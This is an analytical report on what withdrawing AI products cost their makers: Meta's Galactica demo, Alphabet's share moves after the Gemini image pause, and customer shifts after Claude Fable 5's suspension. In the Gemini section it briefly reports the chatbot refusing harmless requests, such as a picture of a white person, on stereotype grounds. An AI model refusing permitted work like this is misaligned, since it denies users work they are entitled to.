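LeCun replied in the comments under Gelman's post that Galactica was a tool for helping scientists write, like a keyboard that predicts a great deal. He compared people who asked it to praise crushed glass to someone who wants to ban kitchen knives because they can stab, and said most of the critics had never tried it. Gelman replied that Meta had put the demo online to find weaknesses, and that asking for the benefits of eating glass was a fair way of finding one. Gelman had the stronger argument, because LeCun had promised much more than a keyboard on launch day, when he said Galactica would generate a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

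Critics mainly objected to Galactica's release, and the takedown itself earned Meta some credit. But it hurt Meta in one lasting way, by giving the story a memorable ending. MIT Technology Review put the three days in its headline, and VentureBeat still called Galactica "doomed" in the web address of an article a year later. BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that repeated conspiracy theories in August 2022, also got a lot of bad press, but far fewer people bring it up as a warning.

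### Why the demo came down

People involved gave different reasons for the takedown. LeCun wrote that the team was so distraught by the reaction that it decided to take the demo down, and that neither the public relations department nor the laboratory's management made the decision. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research, told VentureBeat that Meta closed the demo so that people would not be misled into relying on it. Taylor told Lambert that he wasn't sure he was allowed to discuss the matter, and that the true reasons would astonish people.

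LeCun's and Pineau's accounts are compatible, but Taylor's hint is hard to reconcile with either. If something besides the public criticism forced the decision, Galactica is a weaker example of a firm backing down to protect its reputation. Nobody has said what else might have forced it.

Taylor has been more open about the launch. In a November 2023 statement reproduced by Willison (2023), he said that eight people had built Galactica, about a tenth of the usual number for such a model. He said they were overstretched, "lost situational awareness" and put a base model online "without checks". A base model has been trained to continue text, but not yet to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The team had relied on four disclaimers about hallucination.

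The takedown also cut short the team's effort to learn what scientists would ask, which would have helped in training the next version. Taylor told Lambert that he and his colleagues wanted to be first, knew that they were competing with perhaps 200 people at OpenAI, and saw an early demo as a way of catching up. They got three days of questions, many of them from people trying to provoke outrageous answers. OpenAI began collecting its own conversations less than two weeks later and has continued since.

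### The same faults, two weeks later

ChatGPT also gave fluent but false answers, as OpenAI admitted when it announced the product, yet it became one of the fastest-growing services in history. There are several plausible explanations for the difference.

LeCun attributes Galactica's reception to the company behind it. In *ChatGPT was treated like the 'second coming of the messiah'*, Nolan quotes him as saying that people are impressed by such a tool "if it doesn't come from a big tech company". Ng made a similar point in the week after the takedown, before ChatGPT was released. He thought a lesser-known or more trusted firm would have had more leeway, citing Stability AI, which had met little criticism after releasing an image generator with few safeguards. Taylor believes that memories of Facebook's part in the 2016 US election counted against his team.

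However, LeCun and Taylor had an interest in defending Galactica, which differed from ChatGPT in several ways. OpenAI had used human ratings to train ChatGPT to produce less false and harmful output, while Galactica was a base model. Scientists judged Galactica by whether its papers were true, because Meta had offered it as a scientific tool. Many of ChatGPT's first users wanted a poem or an email, where an invented fact does less damage. ChatGPT was also easier to use. Lambert recalls that Galactica could write a good poem about a sad goldfish, but only if the user formatted the request like the heading of a document.

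Taylor himself doubts that better training would have saved Galactica, and gives much of the credit for ChatGPT's success to its chat interface. BlenderBot 3 is some evidence against the interface explanation and for LeCun's view, since it too was a chatbot and The New York Times (2023) called it a flop. But it also told users that Donald Trump was still president, so its poor quality alone could explain the result. The three products differ in so many respects that nobody can say how much of Galactica's reception was due to Meta's name.

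Meta probably didn't lose the first wave of chatbot users by withdrawing Galactica. It was a specialist's tool that needed careful prompting, and staying online for the 13 days until ChatGPT's launch would hardly have made it a product like ChatGPT.

### LLaMA and Meta's willingness to release

Meta released its next large language model, LLaMA, on 24 February 2023, 99 days after the Galactica demo closed. This time researchers had to apply for access, and Meta offered no commercial licence. Asked why, LeCun blamed the Galactica affair, saying that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) also presents the restrictions as a result of the affair.

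Galactica was probably only part of the reason Meta restricted LLaMA's release to researchers. Meta had done the same in May 2022, six months before the Galactica demo, with a model that had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Taylor recalls that Meta's leadership had earlier refused to let Papers with Code host other people's models because of the legal risk. And according to five people who spoke to The New York Times, the resistance to LLaMA came from Meta's legal and policy teams, which reminded Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook. The newspaper's account doesn't mention Galactica among their arguments.

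In *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, Carpenter (2023) thought it was no coincidence that Meta had said little about generative AI in the months after its two failures. LeCun expressed the general attitude in a tweet that same month, writing that established companies "have less to gain and more to lose than cash-hungry startups" from releasing flawed demos (quoted in Fast Company's *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative*).

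Competition soon changed that attitude. In late January Zuckerberg told his executives that he would reorganise parts of the company around AI, and he wanted a quick release. Meta approved about 4,000 outside researchers for LLaMA and soon had more than 100,000 requests. Within days someone posted the model on the message board 4chan. Two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg in June to complain about the risk of misuse, but Meta had also learned from the leak how many developers wanted the model. On 18 July, eight months after it closed the Galactica demo, Meta released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. Goldman reports that by November 2024 people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times.

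Meta received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with lasting damage to its standing among researchers and developers. Taylor later said that Meta had a very good reputation because of its open models. He also noted that LLaMA succeeded by letting OpenAI go first and then following with something open, a route his team had rejected. If Galactica made Meta more cautious, the effect lasted a few months and may have done the company little harm. LeCun, who had pressed for open release throughout, has since left Meta and raised $1.03 billion for his own start-up, according to Oreskovic (2026).

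### Meta's share price that week

Meta was already in serious trouble with investors. WNYC's *Facebook parent Meta is having a no-good, horrible day* (2022) reported that its shares fell by nearly 25% on 27 October after poor quarterly results, leaving the company worth around $270 billion. Meta announced thousands of layoffs the week before the demo opened. The prices below come from Options Analysis Suite's *META Options History* (2022), which records them shortly before trading closes.

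| Date (2022) | Event | Share price | Change from previous trading day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November | Demo opens | $116.91 | +2.0% |
| 16 November | Demo online | $113.16 | −3.2% |
| 17 November | Demo closes | $111.29 | −1.7% |
| 18 November | Press reports on the takedown | $112.21 | +0.8% |
| 30 November | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | $117.47 | +7.1% |

The largest fall, on 16 November, has an ordinary explanation. Newser's *Target, Other Retailers Weigh Down Markets* (2022) reports that retail and technology shares dropped that day after Target published dismal results. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 1.5%. Meta's abnormal return was about −1.7% if its shares normally moved one for one with the Nasdaq, and about −1.0% if they normally moved one and a half times as much.

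Both figures were well within Meta's normal range at the time. Even excluding the crash of 27 October, its daily share price moves had a standard deviation of about 3.6%, so a one-day abnormal return would have had to reach roughly 7 points to stand out. The Galactica affair had no detectable effect on Meta's market value. A loss of up to about $20 billion could have gone unnoticed in such a turbulent month, but there is no reason to suppose one. The free demo earned nothing, and investors were worried about advertising and Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality. The 7.1% rise on the day ChatGPT appeared is a warning against attributing price moves to AI news on the same day, since a rival's launch is hardly a reason to buy Meta's shares.

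### A demo that nobody depended on

Galactica is good evidence of how experts treat a large company that releases an unreliable product and then withdraws it. They were harsh about the release and fairly kind about the withdrawal. It was easy for them to be kind, because the website had existed for only three days and none of them had built their work around it. Nobody had to find a replacement, and disappointed users had no comparable rival to move to.

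A year later, Meta might have had users who depended on Galactica. Taylor told Lambert that his team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor that many scientists use to write papers, to build in Galactica as a writing assistant that would supply citations on request. If Meta had withdrawn it after scientists came to rely on it there, they would have suddenly lost a tool they worked with, possibly in the week of a deadline, and would have had good reason to blame Meta for the withdrawal as well as for Galactica's faults.

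## The fall in Alphabet's market value after the Gemini image pause

Fifteen months after Meta closed the Galactica demo, Google paused one feature of its Gemini chatbot. Within a week, shares in its parent company, Alphabet, had fallen 5.4%. News outlets first reported a loss of $70 billion in market value, then $96.9 billion. If these sums measured the cost of pausing, listed companies would have good reason not to pause their products.

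### The fault, the pause and the promised return

In early February 2024, Google gave Gemini the ability to create images of people, using its Imagen 2 model. According to Raghavan, the developers had tuned the feature to avoid known failures of image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. They also wanted it to work for users worldwide, so a request for football players or someone walking a dog would produce people of several ethnicities.

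The same variety turned up where it made no sense. Gizmodo (2024) mentions pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) recounts that Gemini also drew the US Founding Fathers as people of colour. One user found that asking for more historical accuracy made the pictures less accurate. Gemini also refused some harmless requests. When Fox News Digital reporters asked for a picture of a white person, it declined on the grounds that the picture would reinforce harmful stereotypes.

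The pictures spread on social media on Wednesday 21 February. Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist", and the criticism became a political row about Google's values as well as mockery of its software. Google announced the pause early the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Google Pauses AI-Made Images of People After Race Inaccuracies* (2024) is timestamped 10:45 UTC, nearly four hours before the US stock market opened.

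Google promised an improved version "soon". Raghavan gave no date in his explanation on Friday, but on Monday Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's AI research division, Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back within a few weeks. It did not return until about August, roughly six months after the pause.

### How a pause can reach a share price

A share price depends on the profits that investors expect a company to earn over many years. A pause can lower that expectation directly if customers who can't use the product stop paying or leave for a rival. For Gemini, this direct loss must have been tiny. base.report, a stock-data site, shows Alphabet's shares trading at about 27 times annual earnings around that time. At that ratio, an $86 billion fall in market value implies that investors expected annual profits to be about $3 billion lower from then on. No reasonable investor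 would have expected that from the absence of a three-week-old image feature that Google hoped to restore within weeks.

If the episode did cause the fall, it must have changed investors' opinion of something much larger than the image feature, probably search, which earned most of Google's money and which chatbots threatened. A pause can affect such opinions because outsiders, who can't inspect a company's models, can infer from it that the company considers a fault serious and can't fix it quickly. They may also expect the company to test later products for longer and release them more slowly.

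The fall in Alphabet's share price made its shareholders poorer on paper, but it did not in itself reduce the company's cash, revenue or number of customers. It could still hurt the company indirectly, for instance because Alphabet pays many employees partly in shares.

### Where the $70 billion and the $96.9 billion come from

The smaller figure is for a single day. Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings* reported on Monday 26 February that the shares had dropped by as much as 4.4%, taking more than $70 billion off Alphabet's market value. Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal* repeated the sum, citing MarketWatch. The shares were still down 4.4% at the close, whereas the 9% often quoted for Alphabet's fall after the Bard advertisement was larger than that day's closing loss.

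The larger figure, $96.9 billion, covers the four trading days from Friday 23 to Wednesday 28 February, and includes the $70 billion. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* cited Dow Jones data showing that Alphabet's market value had fallen from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion since the pause. About five-sixths of the four-day fall in the share price came on Monday.

Fox Business also reported that the S&P 500 fell 0.3% and the Nasdaq Composite 0.6% over the same days. These figures allow a rough event study, the method described earlier for separating the effect of a company's own news from that of the market. If Alphabet normally moves one for one with the Nasdaq (a β of 1), its expected return was −0.6% and its abnormal return was −5.4% + 0.6% = −4.8%, or about $86 billion on a market value of $1.798 trillion. The general market therefore explains only about a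 tenth of the headline loss.

### The event study, day by day

Google announced the pause before trading began on Thursday 22 February, but Fox Business measured the loss in Alphabet's market value from Thursday's close, so its figure leaves out investors' reaction on the first day.

The table below starts from Wednesday's close instead. Alphabet's returns come from MarketBeat's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2024). The market's returns are those of a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, calculated from prices in MarketBeat's *Invesco QQQ (QQQ) Chart & Stock Price History* (2024). The last column assumes a β of 1.

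| Date (2024) | News | Alphabet | Nasdaq-100 fund | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 22 February | Google announces the pause | +1.1% | +2.9% | −1.8% |
| Fri 23 February | Raghavan explains the fault | −0.1% | −0.3% | +0.2% |
| Mon 26 February | Analyst's warning; Hassabis on the feature's return | −4.4% | −0.1% | −4.4% |
| Tue 27 February | Pichai writes to employees | +1.0% | +0.2% | +0.7% |
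| Wed 28 February | – | −1.8% | −0.5% | −1.3% |

Alphabet's shares rose on Thursday, the day of the pause, but much less than the market, so including that day makes the raw loss smaller and the abnormal loss larger. Over all five days, the shares fell 4.3% while the fund gained 2.3%, an abnormal return of −6.6%, or about $117 billion.

That extra loss is doubtful. Quartz reported that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, rose by more than 16% on Thursday and led technology shares upwards, so Alphabet could have trailed an index full of chip makers even if Gemini had no effect. The broader S&P 500 gained 2.1% that day, and Alphabet's abnormal return against that index was only about −1.0%.

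A β of 1 is also an assumption. Alphabet's daily returns over the 12 trading days from 5 to 21 February give a β of about 0.9 against the Nasdaq-100 fund, but 12 days are far too few, and the 95% range for that estimate runs from roughly 0 to 1.8. Adding the 39 trading days from 29 February to 24 April, and leaving out the five days of the event, gives a β of about 0.8 and a narrower range of 0.4 to 1.1. This is a compromise, because economists prefer to estimate β from the period before an event. base.report lists a β of 1.05 without naming the index.

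The choice of β hardly matters for the four days that Fox Business measured, because the market barely moved. With Thursday included, the choice matters more, and a β of 0.8 gives an abnormal return of −6.1% instead of −6.6%.

### Whether the fall stands out from noise

Alphabet's abnormal return, the part of its daily return that the market does not explain, had a standard deviation of about 1.3% on the 51 ordinary days. Because daily ups and downs partly cancel, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days, so over four days it is 1.3% × √4 = 2.6%. By the customary test, a four-day abnormal return must exceed 1.96 × 2.6%, or about 5.1%, to count as unusual.

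| From the close of | To the close of | Alphabet | Abnormal return, β = 1 | Abnormal return, β = 0.8 | Needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | 28 February | −5.4% | −4.7% | −4.8% | 5.1% |
| 21 February | 28 February | −4.3% | −6.6% | −6.1% | 5.7% |
| 21 February | 6 March | −7.8% | −10.9% | −10.3% | 8.1% |
| 21 February | 18 March | +3.6% | +0.8% | +1.4% | 10.8% |

The fall reported in the headlines narrowly fails the test, but it narrowly passes when measured from the correct day. A slightly different estimate of how much the shares usually move would change the results. Options Analysis Suite's *GOOG Options History* (2024) puts the average implied volatility for February, meaning the size of future price swings that option prices imply, at 22.9% a year. That is about 1.4% a day, which raises the five-day threshold to 6.3%, between the two estimates of the abnormal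 return. The shares' actual volatility over the preceding 20 trading days averaged 33.0% a year, which raises the threshold to about 9%, well above both estimates.

The last of these figures is probably too strict because it includes the 7.5% fall of 31 January, when investors reacted to Alphabet's quarterly results. Such a day is a poor guide to ordinary trading, but the days after 22 February may not have been ordinary either.

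Monday 26 February is a clearer case. A single day's abnormal return has to exceed about 2.5% in either direction to stand out, and Monday's was −4.4%. Of the 64 trading days between 24 January and 24 April, only 31 January was worse for Alphabet. This ranking doesn't assume that returns are normally distributed, so it is a useful check on the formula. However, the day attracts attention partly because the fall was so large. As Brav and Heaton argued about single-firm event studies, picking out large falls tends to exaggerate the effect of the news behind them.

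Something specific to Alphabet very probably lowered its share price that Monday. The total loss over the episode is far less certain. The estimate for the five days is about −6.4%, plus or minus 5.7 percentage points, which means a loss of anywhere from about $12 billion to more than $200 billion.

The result also depends heavily on when the measurement stops, as the last two rows of the table show. Fox Business's figure ends at 28 February only because that was the last close before it did the calculation. The same calculation on 6 March would have shown an abnormal loss of nearly $200 billion, easily large enough to pass the test, but by 18 March the loss had become a small gain. A longer window also includes more unrelated news, which is why the threshold rises with every row.

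### The pause, the fault, the row and the analysts

Investors had at least four reasons to sell: Google had paused a feature, it had admitted that the feature was faulty, it was in the middle of a political row, and analysts were asking whether its AI could be trusted. These all emerged within a few days, so the event study can't separate their effects, though their timing helps somewhat.

The faulty pictures were widespread on social media on Wednesday, when Alphabet's shares rose 1.0% and the Nasdaq-100 fund fell 0.4%. On Thursday, investors knew about the pause when trading opened, and the shares rose again, though less than the market. On Friday, the day of Raghavan's explanation, they hardly moved. Event studies assume that prices absorb public news quickly, within hours for a widely followed company. If that holds, neither the original pictures nor the pause explains Monday's fall.

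Thursday's return is therefore the closest we have to a measure of the pause's effect. It was 1.0 to 1.8 points below the market, depending on the benchmark, or about $18 billion to $33 billion of market value. That gap is well within Alphabet's normal daily range, and Nvidia may account for much of it. The row over the pictures was also still growing on Thursday, so the pause wasn't the only news about Gemini that day.

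Investors may have needed the weekend to see what the pause meant, and concluded by Monday that a company that had to switch off a new feature after three weeks was in worse shape than they had supposed. But Hassabis also said on Monday that the feature would be back in a few weeks, which was good news about the pause.

To explain Monday's fall, Bloomberg cited Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, who warned that problems with its AI tools could make Google look like "an unreliable source for AI" and give competitors an opening. He thought new AI features would soon change how people search, and that this alone would help Google's rivals. He expected them to gain even more if many users came to worry about Google's hallucinations and bias.

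Fears for Google's search business, unlike the missing image feature, can justify a loss of tens of billions of dollars. This theory also attributes the fall mostly to Gemini's fault rather than to the pause. Reitzes worried about what Google's AI might tell people, and users would have had more reason to worry if Gemini had kept drawing Black Nazi soldiers. If investors sold because they shared his fear, the pause probably limited the damage.

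"Unreliable" can also mean that a product may disappear. A business that builds on a supplier's AI has reason to mind if features vanish for six months, and this would be a real cost of pausing. Reitzes didn't make that argument in the remarks Bloomberg quoted, and few businesses can have come to depend on Gemini's pictures of people in the three weeks before the pause.

The political row's part in the fall is harder to judge. It could have hurt Alphabet if angry users had left Google Search, if advertisers had stayed away, or if politicians had turned against the company. The row was spreading beyond pictures. Fox Business described written answers that many people found inappropriate, including one that called the question of whether paedophilia is wrong "multifaceted". Pausing the image feature could not settle complaints about text, which is also much closer to Google's search business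 than pictures are. A row that was spreading from pictures to text over the weekend would fit a fall on Monday better than the pause does, though daily share prices cannot confirm this.

On Tuesday Pichai wrote to employees that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and that teams were working around the clock. Fox Business reported the memo in the same article as the $96.9 billion loss. The shares gained 1.0% that day and lost 1.8% the next, but the price was too noisy for either move to show how investors received the apology.

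Options prices gave little sign that investors expected a long crisis or thought Alphabet's main business had suddenly become much riskier. Implied volatility made its largest jump of the month on 26 February, but according to Options Analysis Suite it was still less than a third of the way from its lowest to its highest level of the past year. The expected move in the share price over the following 30 days rose to 7.3%, compared with a February average of 6.6%.

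Monday's fall was most likely a reaction to general doubts about Google's AI, which the row and the analysts' warnings had heightened. At most, the pause contributed by confirming a fault that Google had already admitted the day before.

### What the $96 billion headline leaves out

The article that reported the $96.9 billion loss began with the statement that Alphabet had taken a beating since "pulling the plug" on Gemini's features. The loss did follow the pause, but many readers will have taken this to mean that the pause caused it. The word "fallout" in the headline encourages that reading without specifying what the fallout came from.

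The article's $96.9 billion figure is the fall in Alphabet's value since the previous Thursday, when the pause was already public. It doesn't measure the penalty for pausing, which would require a comparison with Alphabet's value had the faulty feature kept running. Investors would probably have been no happier with another week of users competing to produce the most absurd picture and Musk sharing the results with his followers.

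A loss at a company of Alphabet's size looks more alarming in dollars than as a percentage, because a 1% move in its shares came to $18 billion. Ordinary business news moved Alphabet's value considerably more than the whole Gemini affair did, and in both directions. On 31 January, the company lost more than $140 billion in a day. When it published its next quarterly results on 25 April, its non-voting shares rose 12.2% in after-hours trading, according to YCharts' *Alphabet Inc (GOOG)* (2024).

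### The recovery

The shares kept falling after the headlines. They fell another 2.8% on 4 March, when the market fell 0.4%, and closed at $131.40 on 6 March, 8.8% below their price on the evening of the pause. Convex Trade's *Alphabet (GOOGL) in 2024* gives that as the year's lowest close.

Alphabet's shares then recovered quickly. On 18 March, 25 days after the pause, they rose by 4.6% and closed at $147.68, above their 22 February price of $144.09 for the first time. The Nasdaq-100 fund was almost unchanged over those 25 days, so a rising market does not explain the recovery. By 24 April Alphabet's shares had gained 10.4% since the day of the pause, while the fund had lost 2.6%. Two days later the shares closed at a record $171.95, according to Macrotrends' *Alphabet* (2024), and over the whole of 2024 they gained 37%.

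Gemini still couldn't generate images of people when Alphabet's shares made up their loss, or when they set their record. In late February, Hassabis had said the pause would last a few weeks. It lasted far longer, which should have been bad news if the missing feature worried investors, yet the shares rose during those months. Investors learned of the delay gradually, so an event study can't test its effect, but the effect must have been small compared with whatever was lifting the shares at the time.

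The episode may have cost Alphabet market value despite the recovery, because the shares might have risen further without it. Over the 43 trading days from 23 February to 24 April, an abnormal return would have had to reach about 17% to stand out from noise, so a lasting loss of several per cent, worth tens of billions of dollars, could have gone undetected. Alphabet's 13-point lead over the market in those two months is also too small to show that anything unusual lifted the shares.

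If a fall reverses within a month, investors may have overreacted, or they may have been right to worry and later good news outweighed the bad. In either case, treating the fall measured on 28 February as a permanent loss requires a reason to disregard the value on 18 March.

### Gemini's users and revenue

Lost users would be better evidence of a cost than a share price, but the earliest figure given above for the Gemini app dates from October 2024. Images of people had returned about two months before then, so the figure can't show whether use dipped in the spring. The app's rapid growth over the following winter suggests that the pause did not seriously harm it, though it may have slowed growth for a while. For about six months, anyone who wanted a picture of a person had to use another company's image generator, and some of those people must have kept using it.

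Revenue figures are even less useful, because Alphabet divides its business into Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets, and Google Services alone includes search, YouTube, Android and Chrome. Even a few hundred thousand cancelled Gemini subscriptions would be too small to notice in a total of that size. At an illustrative $20 a month, 300,000 subscribers who left for six months would have cost Google $36 million, about 0.04% of the headline $96.9 billion fall in market value.

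## Where customers went when Claude Fable 5 was suspended

When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, customers lost the company's most capable and most expensive model, whereas Google's pause removed a minor feature that hardly anyone paid for.

A customer whose model is switched off may move to another model from the same supplier, which then keeps the revenue, though less of it if the replacement is cheaper. If the customer moves to a competitor, the supplier loses the revenue, perhaps for good if the customer likes the new model. Other customers wait, and the supplier gets some of their revenue later.

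Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 because the government ordered it to. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. Customers may forgive a supplier more readily for obeying the law than for withdrawing a product by choice, so a voluntary withdrawal could cost more. But Anthropic couldn't promise that the government wouldn't order another suspension.

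### From Fable 5 to Opus 4.8

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute to find out when it would stop working. The model replied for the last time shortly before 9:58 pm. A minute later, an error message directed him to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model.

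Customers whose software relied on Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 under the same account and contract. Opus 4.8 was already Fable 5's backup. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, Fable 5 had passed it requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry since the launch. A shutdown of every Claude model would have forced customers to go to another company or stop work, so the suspension probably drove away far fewer of them.

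### Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic

Customers' moves should show up fastest on OpenRouter, a gateway for developers. In *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an independent analyst uses OpenRouter's daily records to calculate each supplier's share of prompt tokens, which cover the text users send to a model but not its replies.

| Supplier | 2–8 June (before launch) | 9–15 June (launch and suspension) | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
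|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| All traffic, in trillions of tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

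Anthropic's share rose by 1.6 percentage points in the launch week, although Fable 5 was available for less than four days of it, and then fell by 3.1 points. Its volume fell much less because traffic on the gateway was growing. Anthropic handled about 4.6 trillion prompt tokens in the week before the launch, 5.95 trillion in the launch week and 5.63 trillion in the last full week of June. The last figure is 5% lower than in the launch week but 23% higher than before the launch.

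Anthropic's loss is the difference between the 5.63 trillion tokens it handled that week and the number it would have handled with Fable 5 still available. It would have handled 6.1 trillion with its pre-launch share and 6.6 trillion with its launch-week share, so the actual total is 8% below the lower estimate and 15% below the higher one. The true gap could be larger, because Fable 5 might have kept gaining users, or smaller, because some of the launch-week traffic surely came from people trying out a new model.

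In the table in *Quantitative Analysis*, DeepSeek, Tencent and Google each lost more share on OpenRouter than Anthropic did between the first and last weeks of June, although their models stayed available. After the launch week, MiniMax's volume fell by about a fifth and Tencent's by about a tenth. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that Anthropic was the only major supplier to miss out on the gateway's growth. Swings in share of two or three points within a month were evidently normal on OpenRouter, so Anthropic's fall would not have stood out without the news about Fable 5.

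Prompt tokens are also a poor measure of revenue. A developer who moved from Fable 5 to the cheaper Opus 4.8 and sent the same text would have reduced Anthropic's revenue without changing its share of tokens.

### How much of GLM-5.2's gain came from Fable 5

*Quantitative Analysis* attributes most of Anthropic's loss to GLM-5.2, a coding model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). It cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5, and Z.ai published its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. GLM's share of traffic rises from zero to 6.7% within two weeks in the weekly table.

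The zero is misleading because the weekly table apparently counts only GLM-5.2. Daily figures in the same analysis show that an older model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion prompt tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the gateway's traffic. With both models included, GLM's share rose from nearly 2% to about 7%, a gain of a little over five points.

The timing of the jump in GLM traffic suggests that the new model, GLM-5.2, attracted it. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the suspension, GLM-5.1 handled only 50 billion tokens, less than usual. Traffic should have jumped that day if developers had been switching from Fable 5 to GLM. The jump came on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and continued on Wednesday, when the company published the weights.

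Most of the extra traffic went at first to the old model, GLM-5.1. Its traffic reached 232 billion tokens on Tuesday and 346 billion on Wednesday, then fell to 67 billion by Friday as GLM-5.2 took over. The analyst couldn't determine whether software had diverted requests automatically or developers had switched by hand.

Monday's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers replacing Fable 5 had little reason to choose GLM-5.1. Some may have been waiting for GLM-5.2. JavaGuide's *Claude Fable 5 Banned While GLM‑5.2 Opens to All Users* reported that Z.ai had opened GLM-5.2 to all subscribers of its own coding plan around the time of the suspension.

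Developers had also been moving to cheaper models for months. Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March to more than half, according to *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026). In the June table, four Chinese suppliers already had two-thirds of the traffic the week before Fable 5 came out. A good new model at a low price would probably have done well on OpenRouter in any month.

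Leaving GLM-5.2's tokens out of the total roughly corrects for its launch. Anthropic's share of the remaining traffic was 19.1% before Fable 5 launched, 20.7% in the launch week and 18.9% in the last week of June. By this measure, Anthropic lost the share it had gained from Fable 5's launch and little more. The correction assumes that GLM-5.2 took traffic from all suppliers in proportion to their size. It probably took proportionally more from Anthropic, since many developers use Claude for programming.

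The suspension may also have helped GLM-5.2 by giving it publicity. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes one assessment that it was the best coding model "if you take Fable out of the equation", and Reuters reported on the two models together. Fewer developers might have tried GLM-5.2 if Fable 5 had still been on sale. Some developers built working programs with it over a weekend for about $20, while others complained that its reasoning went in circles. It also used about 42,000 tokens for work that took OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 16,000, so the saving was smaller than the difference in list prices.

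GLM-5.2 kept its position after Fable 5 returned. Asplund's figures from later in the summer are about 570 billion tokens a day for GLM-5.2 and 250 trillion a month for the whole gateway. GLM-5.2's share was therefore nearly 7%, much the same as in late June. He may count tokens differently, so the match could be partly coincidence. The stable share could mean that people chose GLM-5.2 for its price, but it could also mean that customers left Anthropic in June and never came back.

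### What paying businesses did

Ramp's monthly index still counts a business that dropped Claude in mid-June as a June customer, so July and August are the better test. The May figures below are calculated from the June changes Ramp published.

| Month (2026) | Paid Anthropic | Change in points | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | – | 39.6% |
| June | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% |
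| August | 43.8% | +0.3 | – |

The June figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), the July figures from its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and the August figure from its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Ramp changed its method with the May edition, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, so the figures for May through August are comparable with one another but not with April's. Under the old method, Anthropic was at 34.4% in April, up 3.8 points in a month.

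Anthropic gained business customers during the suspension and in both of the following months, while OpenAI's share slipped by 0.1 points in June. Few businesses, if any, can therefore have left Anthropic altogether. Its growth slowed, and the suspension might have deterred some new customers. But growth was weakest in August, when Fable 5 had been back for weeks and Ramp saw AI adoption slowing overall.

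Ramp also tracks platforms that offer hundreds of models through one service, as a rough measure of demand for open and Chinese models. In June, 5.8% of the businesses that paid for AI used one, and 93.2% of those also paid Anthropic. These businesses spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, up 21% from May, so they seem to have added cheaper models to their existing spending. However, the 93.2% could include businesses that sharply cut their spending on Claude.

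At first sight, card payments show a larger shift. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), by Slash, a financial-services company with more than 10,000 business clients, reports that Anthropic's share of its clients' AI spending rose from 47.59% in June to 67.86% in July, while OpenAI's fell from 49.92% to 29.97%. The share of software companies and start-ups with meaningful spending on both suppliers also fell, from 26.8% to 15.4%. These changes could mean that customers turned to OpenAI when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and came back when the model returned.

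However, Slash's index of total AI spending fell from 782 in May to 474 in June, then rose to 990 in July. Fable 5 wasn't on sale in May, so its suspension can't explain the 39% fall from May to June. Based on the index and Anthropic's share of it, spending on Anthropic roughly tripled between June and July. Fable 5's return can't explain that either, because it made up only about a tenth of what Ramp's clients spent on Anthropic's models in July.

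More likely, a few large clients paid big bills in some months and not in others. Slash warns about occasional large charges, and it found that one client accounted for about 80% of July spending on Runway, a smaller AI supplier. OpenAI's rise may also have begun before the suspension. Slash's *Where Businesses Put Their AI Budgets in June 2026* (2026) reported that OpenAI had recently gained significant share. That finding was based on the 30 days to 24 June, more than half of which came before Fable 5 went offline.

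### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion in May and reached $65 billion in July. The company calculates the May figure by multiplying the previous 28 days' revenue by 13, according to Evans (2026), and includes money it passes on to the cloud companies that sell its models. OpenAI leaves such payments out, so the two firms' figures are hard to compare.

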